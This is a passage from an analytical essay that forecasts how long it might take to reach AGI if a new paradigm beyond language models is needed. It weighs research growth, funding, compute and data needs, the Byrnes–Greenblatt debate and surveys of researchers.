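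Growth is easier to measure, although the result depends on what one counts. The table uses Stanford's figures for publications and separate figures for two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The conference figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the statistics site Paper Copilot, ICML's 2026 fact sheet and Wikipedia's *International Conference on Machine Learning*.

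| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in computer science | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 9% |
| ICML attendance | 2,429 (2017) | About 8,000 (2025) | 16% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 3,240 (2017) | 21,575 (2025) | 27% |
| ICML submissions | 1,037 (2015) | 12,107 (2025) | 28% |

In 2026 ICML received 24,661 submissions, twice as many as the year before. Attendance also rose, to more than 22,000, so some of that increase was real. But submissions overstate the growth in research effort. At ICLR (2026), another large conference, the organisers had to check papers for references to works that do not exist, a common sign of careless AI use. About 20% of that year's submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review. The rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on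 the committee.

Experienced researchers also inflate the count by splitting one idea into several papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues call these "thinly sliced contributions" and report growing concern about submissions that do not necessarily advance the field. A growth rate of 20% a year is therefore only an illustration, roughly midway between the growth rates for publications and submissions.

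### How much goes to alternatives

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. After Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reported their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their combined planned capital spending for the year at about $725 billion. AMI raised about 0.14% of that amount.

The two sums are only roughly comparable. AMI will spend its money over several years, partly on salaries. The $725 billion is one year's spending on buildings, chips and other equipment, much of it to serve customers. The same data centres could also train a successor to language models. If we guess that AMI spends its money evenly over four years and that a tenth of the capital spending supports research on language models, AMI's share rises to about 0.4%.

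The original share also counts only AMI, which is one of the alternatives. Adding the $1.1 billion that Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised doubles the share to about 0.3%. Including university groups and teams inside the large companies would increase it further, but nobody publishes a total for them.

Published papers suggest a more varied field. Of the 258,000 AI publications in 2024, Stanford HAI labels about 53,000 as natural language processing and 34,000 as generative AI. Even if no paper had both labels, two-thirds would have neither. Most of that work applies existing methods to images, medicine or engineering, so it can't all count as a search for a new paradigm. The 1,300 papers that LeCun says mention JEPA span several years and equal about 0.5% of the number of AI publications in 2024.

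### Measuring the wait in effort

Lindy's law puts the median wait at nine years because nine years have passed since the transformer. But researchers did much more work in the ninth year than in the first. To allow for this, replace the years in the formula with the total effort spent:

P(no breakthrough yet) = past effort / (past effort + further effort)

The median wait ends when further effort equals past effort. Suppose the field did one unit of work in the first year after the transformer and 20% more each year after that. The nine years add up to 20.8 units. The next three years would supply 5.2, 6.2 and 7.4 units, or 18.8 in all, and the total would pass 20.8 early in the fourth year. The median wait is therefore about 3.2 years.

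| Growth in effort per year | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 9%, like AI publications | 2 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| 20%, illustrative | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years |
| 27%, like NeurIPS submissions | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |

Growth shortens the long waits most. If effort grows by 20% a year, the wait until a breakthrough is 75% likely falls from 27 years to 7. Most of the drop in the median comes from past growth. If effort had grown by 20% a year until now and then stopped growing, the median would still be only about 4.4 years, because the nine years of work so far would equal less than half as many years of work at today's pace.

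The calculation changes if only the search for alternatives counts. If that effort has been flat since 2017 and stays flat, the median wait is nine years. If it has been shrinking by 5% a year as researchers moved to language models, the median wait is about 17 years.

Research effort is probably not flat from 2026 onwards. AMI and Ineffable have together raised about a hundred times as much as Keen, Sutton's company, had by 2023. Research does not grow in direct proportion to money, but if the search for alternatives was flat for nine years and has now tripled, the median wait for one also falls to three years.

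### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Both versions of the calculation assume that a unit of effort is as likely to produce a breakthrough now as it was in 2018, but the record since deep learning suggests that it is less likely. Paper Copilot lists about 13,400 NeurIPS submissions from 2011 to 2017, the period between deep learning and the transformer on Alexander's list, and about 90,000 from 2018 to 2025. If the later submissions had been as likely to contain a breakthrough as the earlier ones, the field should have produced six or seven more advances the size of the transformer, but it has not produced one that researchers agree on.

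The comparison is weak evidence against a median of three years, because it rests on one earlier gap and a successor may already exist unrecognised. Good ideas may have become harder to find, or most of the new researchers may be refining the transformer. The number of submissions may also be a poor measure of how much effort goes into finding a new paradigm.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that they are. It compared the growth of research effort with the progress that effort produced in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. Computer chips kept doubling in density at a steady rate, but by the end of the period studied this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also found that research productivity across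 the economy, meaning progress per unit of effort, had fallen by more than 5% a year since the 1930s.

If the same 5% annual decline applied to AI, 20% annual growth in effort would amount to 14% growth in effective effort (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14), and the median wait would be four years instead of three. If each unit of effort lost value as fast as total effort grew, the median wait would return to nine years. Bloom and his colleagues measured steady improvement in areas such as chips and crop yields, so their 5% may not apply to rare new methods.

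Alexander accepts that easy ideas run out, but he argues at Astral Codex Ten that fields also gain researchers and that the two effects usually cancel, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. That would justify counting in years and keeping the figure of nine. He then argues that advances in AI should come faster than this, because the field's workforce has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add to it. The chip industry fits the first part of his argument well, since it needed enormously more researchers just to keep its pace. The second part requires research effort in AI to grow faster than the problems get harder, and there is no sign of that yet in the NeurIPS figures.

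### Does a large field help or hinder a new idea?

LeCun thinks the industry's growth has narrowed its research. Observer reports that at the VivaTech conference in June 2026, he called much of Silicon Valley "LLM-pilled" and argued that the result was a "monoculture" of AI systems that are powerful in some areas but limited in the same ways. His experience at Meta partly supports this view. His project began there with the backing of the company's leaders, but conditions became less favourable as Meta concentrated on catching up with its rivals.

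Investors then backed him outside Meta, but, as Bouchard feared, they may be less willing to back researchers who are not famous. Sutton has reportedly said that basic AI research is hard to fund, even though his reputation makes it easier for him than for most people.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives another reason why a new paradigm may stay underfunded. He expects it to attract little attention or money until it can do things that language models can't. That standard is already high, and it rises whenever language models improve. In 2012, a neural network could attract wide attention by recognising photographs better than its competitors. A new learning algorithm that matched the best language model of 2023 would be a remarkable scientific result, but it would have few customers in 2026.

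Alexander replies that this neglect would end if language models stopped improving, because the companies would then turn to existing proposals. Their size would let them test many at once. This is plausible for proposals that need only money and engineers. But if language models stall and still bring in a lot of money, as Sutskever thinks possible, the companies would have less pressure to switch. This would also work only if the right proposal already existed, and researchers will have written fewer proposals if most of them have been working on language models.

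Research on other sciences gives LeCun some support. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations go increasingly to already famous papers, and new papers are less likely to disrupt earlier work. They suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After such a death, outsiders published about 8% more papers in the scientist's field, and an unusually large share of those papers became highly cited.

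AI researchers may resist new ideas less than life scientists do, because they can compare a new method with old ones on a shared test. The transformer replaced the LSTM within a few years, in a field that was growing fast, because it translated better and trained faster. It came from researchers trying to improve machine translation, which was already a mainstream commercial product, so mainstream work can produce a new paradigm. Shared tests would be less helpful for the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects, which would perform badly until late in its development.

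The monoculture is also stronger in products than in research. According to Stanford HAI, companies released 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and universities released one, but universities wrote about two-thirds of AI publications in 2024. Universities can therefore keep working on unfashionable ideas, though they cannot easily test them at full scale. Companies also share ideas with universities less freely than they once did. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

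So an estimate of the effort going into a new paradigm should include researchers working on language models, but count only part of their work. If a tenth of that work helped to find alternatives, that tenth would still exceed the combined work of all the groups openly working on a replacement.

### Could AI systems find it themselves?

If AI systems could do research on their own, research effort could grow much faster than the number of people. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the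 research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

An outside test showed the same division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they test open-ended research more directly than a company's figures on its own work do.

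ICLR's organisers, who have seen far more AI-assisted research, write that current systems seem to have "poor taste in research questions" even when their results are correct. Their view comes partly from papers by people who could not check the work, so it may understate what the same systems can do for an expert. But taste is especially important in the search for a paradigm, because the hard part is choosing which of many unpromising ideas deserves years of work.

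If half the work of finding a new paradigm were engineering and half were choosing ideas and interpreting results, AI that did all the engineering instantly and nothing else would only double the speed of the search. A nine-year median would fall to 4.5 years. If engineering were 90% of the work, the search would go ten times as fast and the median would fall to under a year. The 2026 evidence shows that AI can take over much of the engineering, but nobody has measured how much of the search is engineering.

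Byrnes expects language models to have only a small effect on the search for a new paradigm, since he regards them as one more research tool, like a programming library. In *Foom & Doom 1* he doubts that they will ever become good enough to work as independent researchers. He adds that he is not sure he would care if they did find the new paradigm, because his main concern is what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for someone planning safety work, but whether language models could find the paradigm matters a great deal for a forecast, since automated researchers could greatly shorten a 25-year search.

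That comparison was easier to defend in June 2025 than it is now, because agents can take a research question and carry out the experiments, which no programming library can do. But he could still be right about the part of research that matters most to him, finding a new learning algorithm, because agents that do a skilled engineer's work have not yet shown that they can do this. The agents' owners will also probably use them mostly to improve language models, at least while those models keep improving.

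### Cheaper experiments

Growth in computing power is another reason to expect a shorter wait, even if language models do no research. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. If a laboratory's capacity grew at that rate, an experiment that used all of it in 2022 would use less than 1% of it in 2026. Researchers could then test many ideas at a scale where they could once test only one.

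Some people expect this to matter most at the scale of the human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities. One H100 can perform about that many. At that rate, the brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds. A thousand H100s running at 40% efficiency could do the same number in about a month. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $1.4 million, and AMI's $1.03 billion would pay for more than 700 of them.

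Carlsmith's figure could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred or more. If each run cost a hundred times as much, AMI could afford only seven. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, which is less than Carlsmith's figure would suggest. If so, researchers have had enough hardware for years, and building more data centres does little to bring the discovery closer.

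Making experiments cheaper helps most with ideas that work only at large scale. Language models were one example, since it was hard to predict from small models what large ones would do. A brain-like algorithm might show its advantage in a simulation on a single desktop computer, in which case the time needed to find it would depend on how many people were looking.

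## How long would it take to get from a new paradigm to AGI?

Byrnes gives the shortest estimate. Once a new method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence within about two years, and possibly within the same week. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks the first versions will be weak and expensive and will take longer to improve. Alexander's view lies between theirs. He expects scaling up to go quickly because the data centres already exist. Much of the disagreement is about how inefficient the first working version will be.

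### Byrnes's case for two years or less

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do the upper end of that range in two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. He reads that scenario as assuming millions of person-years for the same step.

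His main reason is that he expects a fairly simple core algorithm. He argues that anything that could stop such a system short of superintelligence would also stop it from using language or doing useful intellectual work, so few obstacles would remain once it could do those things. The system would not be limited to human knowledge, because it would not get its abilities by copying human text. Developers could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies and merge what they learn. If developers got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which he thinks would become much easier to use once someone understood the brain's algorithm in outline.

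Byrnes cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy, as evidence that brains do not depend on imitation. A language model trained on no language would never create one. But the children built their language together over years, and younger children made it more regular. The example shows that people can go beyond what they copy, but not that one learner can do so quickly.

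Byrnes starts counting late in a paradigm's development, when people already use the method widely for intellectual work or when many of them believe it will soon lead to AGI. Suppose a laboratory demonstrates the key idea in 2030, hardly anyone pays attention until 2037, and superintelligence follows in 2039. Byrnes's two-year estimate would be right, even though the time from demonstration to AGI could be almost nine years.

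His starting point also moves closer to AGI as language models improve, because a new method has to impress people who already have those models. This is partly why his forecast of the remaining time to AGI is short.

### Greenblatt's reply

In a reply under the essay, Greenblatt argued that researchers will have a weaker version of the new method before a complete one, and that they may combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. Progress might then speed up without a sudden jump. He expects someone with a very large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

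Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about whether imitation would help. Byrnes argued that a clever person who hears a remark she doesn't understand will ask what it means, and that a reflex to repeat it would only get in her way. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that an AI system could do so more because it can take in far more data. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, because developers need only find some use for human data, as DeepMind did when it began AlphaStar's training with recorded human matches. Borrowing from language models could shorten the total lag while lengthening the period in which the method is impressive but not yet superhuman.

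Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might build something impressive with a few of them and then spend years finding the rest. Someone else compared this to developing a steam engine. Engineers got there through a series of cruder working machines, but a person copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

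Greenblatt also used figures from Go, because Byrnes had cited AlphaZero as a system that needed little extra work to pass human level. He put a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the median human player and strongly superhuman play at 7.5, which is 3 above the best human. He estimated that each tenfold increase in computing raised AlphaZero's skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations, and that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play therefore took 30 to 300 times as much computing.

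He expects slower gains in general intellectual work, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute around the level of top humans. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he bases this estimate partly on exam results, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He says the estimate has huge error bars.

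The table applies these rates to the same increase. The waits assume that the first skilled system already uses the largest cluster anyone can build, that clusters grow 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as the world's AI capacity, and that the algorithms do not improve.

| Gain per tenfold increase in computing | From skilled to the best human | From skilled to strongly superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 4 times the computing, 1 year | 24 times, 3 years |
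| 2 standard deviations | 18 times, 2 years | 560 times, 5 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 120 times, 4 years | 40,000 times, 9 years |

If the first skilled system ran on ten H100 chips instead, even a 40,000-fold increase would take only 400,000 chips, which the largest companies could supply almost at once. So Greenblatt's figures support a long climb only if it starts on a big cluster. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that it may not, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. A start-up or university group could therefore find the method first and bring it to human level with whatever machines it had.

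### Would the long run of small improvements recur?

Byrnes says he can't see what could still hold back a system that already does impressive work after hundreds more person-years of research. Greenblatt answers that inefficiency could, because an early version might need 1,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time.

Researchers have spent years making the same basic language-model method more efficient, which seems to support Greenblatt. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that this work achieved less than people think. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year.

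He relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed key innovations from small models one after another, they could account for less than a factor of ten. From other papers, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. In MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same group explains that most of the gains came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. The main example is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

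Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He splits the 600-fold saving into rough factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware and 8 for better data. He expects the next paradigm not to depend on training data for its abilities, so it would have no equivalent of the gain from better data. Excluding the hardware gain too would leave only about a factor of 12 for researchers to find.

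That may be too optimistic, since a system that learns from experience still needs training environments. Building good ones could take as long as collecting good text did.

Critics also dispute Byrnes's figures for language models. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach's group had not tested, including a training algorithm said to double efficiency by itself. A member of the group replied that these came after the period they had studied. Byrnes raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10 after such comments. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls much faster. Its author expects about a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

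Researchers would close Greenblatt's thousandfold gap in a little over two years at a 20-fold reduction each year, but they would need 26 years at Byrnes's 30% a year. Byrnes's low figure for language models therefore supports his case only if the first impressive version of the new method is already nearly as efficient as the brain. Otherwise, slow algorithmic progress is a reason to expect a long lag, unless developers can compensate with more chips.

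Byrnes does not consider the comparison with language models strong evidence in either direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats the importance of scale as only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a bad guide to the future. Byrnes quotes a much bolder claim from Paul Christiano, who thought in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the data, hardware and other software of 2017, could plausibly get close to the state of the art in three years. That would take 60 person-years, only twice Byrnes's upper figure, to nearly match what took the field 27 years.

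### Are the data centres enough?

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly supply enough computing to train a model the size of a human brain. The amount needed depends on the method. Byrnes guesses a thousandth of what GPT-4 used, or about 2 × 10²² operations. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* describes a larger estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who started from the computing a brain does over a lifetime, about 10²⁴ operations. She multiplied this by a factor, centred on 1,000, for how much less efficient computers might be.

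The table gives the number of H100s needed to finish training in a month, again at 40% efficiency. The last column gives the number needed if the method runs 100 times slower because it is poorly suited to the chips.

| Operations needed | H100s, good fit | H100s, poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² (Byrnes) | 20 | 2,000 |
| 10²⁴ (a human lifetime) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10²⁷ (a thousandfold less efficient) | 1 million | 100 million |

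The world's AI chips have the computing power of about 17 million H100s, so Alexander is right in most of these cases. Only a method that was both a thousand times less efficient than the brain and badly suited to the chips would need more computing power than that.

However, his account of the transformer's five years leaves out a cause of delay that more data centres would not remove. In 2019, 10²⁴ operations would have cost about $10 million, and DeepMind had already trained AlphaStar with about 10²³. GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, which would have cost about $3 million at 2019 prices. A large company could easily have afforded that. Part of the delay came from companies not knowing that a bigger language model would be worth the money. They are now much more willing to believe this about language models, but they might hesitate again over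 an unfamiliar method.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available computers, whether or not it is the best. Capsule networks, for example, lost out because they relied on operations that ran badly on chips designed for large matrix multiplications. Byrnes suspects that newer GPUs are even better tailored to transformers, which would put a very different method at a greater disadvantage.

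Byrnes's calculation shows how much the fit between algorithm and chip can matter. He estimates that the brain performs up to 10¹⁴ simple operations per second, close to the speed he gives for the RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. He thought there was a 75% chance that one computer with this GPU could run a human-level system at human speed. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the chip reaches 10¹⁴ operations per second, or at best 10¹⁵, only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. The brain's operations are sparse, meaning few of the possible connections are active at any moment, and a GPU handles that pattern badly.

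A training run of 2 × 10²² operations would take one RTX 4090 nearly eight years at the speed Byrnes uses, or about eight months at the commenter's highest speed. The shorter time fits Byrnes's remark in *Foom & Doom 1* that training on one gaming GPU might take "many months". He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s instead and finish in a couple of weeks.

He answers the question of fit with the good point that nobody needs to copy the brain's operations exactly. He compares this to software that imitates an old Nintendo console. A near-perfect imitation needed a processor running 1,000 times as fast as the original, while a good-enough one needed about 8 times the speed. Similarly, once researchers understood what the brain's algorithm does, they could write a version that suited the chips. But they would need to understand the algorithm well enough to know what they could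 safely leave out.

Memory could be a harder limit than speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If a system needed one byte for every synapse, just running it would take the memory of about 1,250 H100s. Byrnes argues that what the brain has learned fits into much less, at most 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 can hold.

### How fast can a system gather experience?

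Having enough hardware to run an AI system does not mean having enough to train it. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which trained on about 5 million games of Go. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play that many.

Computers can fit a lot of practice into a short time mainly by doing it in parallel. A commenter on *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* noted that AlphaZero trained in hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at a reasonable speed. They expected a more general system to benefit from even more parallel experience, since it could learn more from each batch when tasks are harder and more varied.

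Byrnes relies on the same technique. He assumes that training can run more than 100 times as fast as human development, by combining faster and parallel experience. A hundredfold speed-up would turn 18 years into about nine weeks, but his figure of a couple of weeks would require a speed-up of around 470 times.

In programming and mathematics, this seems achievable, because a computer can run the tests. AGI as defined here only has to do intellectual work, so it may never need a robot. But if LeCun and Sutton are right that understanding the world requires acting in it, the speed of physical experience matters.

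A person is awake for about 105,000 hours before turning 18. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would collect that many hours of data in under a week. Real collection has been slower but is speeding up. Google's RT-1 project, published in 2022, took 17 months to record 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours of object-handling data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would collect another 105,000 hours in under eleven weeks.

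Most such recordings show people controlling robots or tools, so they are better suited to imitation than to learning from the system's own mistakes. The amount of data needed is also uncertain. A system that learned 1,000 times less efficiently than a person would need 105 million hours, which would take the thousand robots more than 14 years.

Simulation can provide experience using far fewer resources. OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, had about 13,000 years of simulated practice. But engineers only had to simulate one hand and one cube, whose shape and movements they could describe precisely. A busy kitchen would be much harder to simulate, and customers deciding whether to trust a new company would be harder still.

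Some experience also has to happen in order. A thousand copies can each run a shop for a day, but together they will not learn what happens to a shop in its second year. People learn to run businesses despite this limit because they apply much of what they have learned elsewhere. A system that generalised as well as people do could manage with few long trials, but one that needed thousands of complete examples would have to wait for them, however many chips it had.

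### Signs of a short or long lag

Someone watching a new method could look for these signs:

| What to check | Favours a short lag | Favours a long lag |
|---|---|---|
| Computing behind the first impressive result | A few chips | A large data centre |
| Experience needed for a new task | About as much as a person needs | Thousands of times as much |
| Main operations | Dense matrix multiplication | Sparse, irregular operations |
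| Source of the gains | One central idea | Many parts, each adding a little |
| Use of language models | Can build on their knowledge | Must start from nothing |
| Feedback | Immediate and checkable by computer | Months of waiting in the real world |
| Effect of scale | Small tests predict large results | The advantage appears only in large runs |

Researchers could check most of these soon after the first demonstration. The effect of scale is harder to judge early, because some advantages appear only in large runs. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, this was true of the most effective changes in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Those changes helped its developers train it in about 2.8 million GPU hours, while a comparable Llama model took 31 million on more powerful chips.

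JEPA already shows several of the signs of a short lag. It uses ordinary deep learning operations, and researchers have got results with small models and little robot data. But V-JEPA 2 first needed training on a huge amount of internet video, and nobody has shown that a larger JEPA could plan a project lasting months. If one could, developers would still have to find out whether it could learn from small amounts of slow feedback, as people do.

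## How much does the condition change the overall forecast?

This example assumes an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 if today's methods are enough. A 50% chance that AGI requires a new paradigm would lower the overall forecast to between 49% and 60%, and an 80% chance would lower it to between 31% and 48%. The inputs are illustrative, but the probability that a new paradigm is needed affects the result more than any other input, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

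### What surveys of researchers found

The most frequently quoted figure comes from a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 participants, of whom 67% worked in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% figure is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people.

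The question covered all current approaches, including LeCun's own JEPA, so the result is not clear support for his claim that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, although Fortune (2025) presented it that way. Someone who expected language models to become AGI once they could learn continually might also have answered "unlikely". According to The Decoder, the panel behind the study named long-term planning, continual learning and episodic memory as gaps in current systems. Developers might fill any of these gaps with an added component.

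Brodsky reports in *Beyond big models* that most of the researchers think deep learning alone is not enough, which goes beyond what the survey question asked. Another part of the survey gives this claim some support. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Most of these respondents worked on reasoning themselves, so they may have favored symbolic methods more than other researchers do.

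The share of people who doubt that scaling will succeed also differs from the probability that it will fail. If the 76% who doubted it gave scaling a 20% chance of success on average, and the others gave it 60%, the overall average would be about 30%. That would leave a 70% chance that something more is needed.

A newer survey found less doubt about current methods. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods suffice and 26.2% said they might. The wording and sample differ from AAAI's, so the two results do not show a trend. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error around the 52.4% figure would run from about 43% to 62%.

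Of the same respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. At least 18% must therefore have said both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years. The survey's definition of AGI was easier to meet than one that requires doing essentially all intellectual tasks. It required a system to do a wide range of them at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for.

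Researchers have also been poor judges of which methods would matter. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from more than a decade ago, respondents could pick several approaches as likely to contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science was picked by 47.9%, artificial neural networks, which all of today's leading systems use, by 39.6%, and methods "currently completely unknown" by 32.5%.

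### The evidence of 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. On its hardest level, Tier 4, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the test, found errors in 42% of the problems across all levels, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. The two scores therefore come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to solve, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the others.

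The larger caveat is that someone had already posed each FrontierMath problem and knew its answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two questions that people often treat as one: whether current methods will keep improving, and whether that improvement will lead to general intelligence. FrontierMath is strong evidence on the first question but weaker evidence on the second.

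ARC-AGI-3 is more directly relevant to the second. Astra's score of 62.7% makes it hard to argue that a language model cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. But the games respond immediately to every move, and few jobs give such quick feedback.

AI systems have also begun to write mathematics of their own. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still under review.

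These results count against Byrnes's expectation that imitation levels off at existing human knowledge. But most of the proofs answer questions that people had already posed, and such proofs cannot settle whether training on human text confines a system to human concepts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats that as an open problem.

The best evidence for the condition comes from outside mathematics. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that nobody can buy a household robot that clears the table and fills the dishwasher.

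The comparison with the teenager leaves out the roughly 100,000 waking hours before the first driving lesson. AGI could also exist without a good household robot. LeCun's examples matter mainly as a sign that current systems need far more practice than people do. If the same is true of office work, it would keep them from taking over many jobs. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This supports the broadest version of the condition, which counts continual learning as a new paradigm.

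AI research also still needs people to direct it, as the evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI and Kirgis's experiment showed, but the newest evidence suggests that AI is speeding up the work. Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reported on 5 November that its AI development was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

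If the finding is right, current methods will get further by 2035 than their past pace suggests. It is less clear whether AI systems built with these methods could also invent the methods that replace them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a strong form of the sceptical view, in which systems built on today's architectures can neither become AGI nor invent the architecture that would.

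### Does reinforcement learning still rest on imitation?

As of 2026, Byrnes's reply to results like these is that language models still owe their abilities mainly to imitation, even after extensive reinforcement learning. A 2025 experiment by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gives him some support. Given hundreds of attempts at each problem, models from before reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as the same models after it. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones.

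Making good answers more frequent can still produce a new ability. Suppose a model finds the right step in a proof once in 1,000 attempts, and training raises that to one in two. A proof that needs two such steps would have succeeded once in a million attempts before training, and now succeeds once in four. The trained model can then earn rewards on problems that the original would almost never have solved. So even if Byrnes is right about where each step came from, he could be underestimating what a model can achieve by combining them.

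This process works only where a computer can tell good attempts from bad ones, and nobody has a reliable automatic check for a research agenda or a business plan. The dispute is therefore about whether skills learned on checkable work carry over to other work. Ruthenis predicted in March 2025 that they would not.

### How Ruthenis's predictions have done

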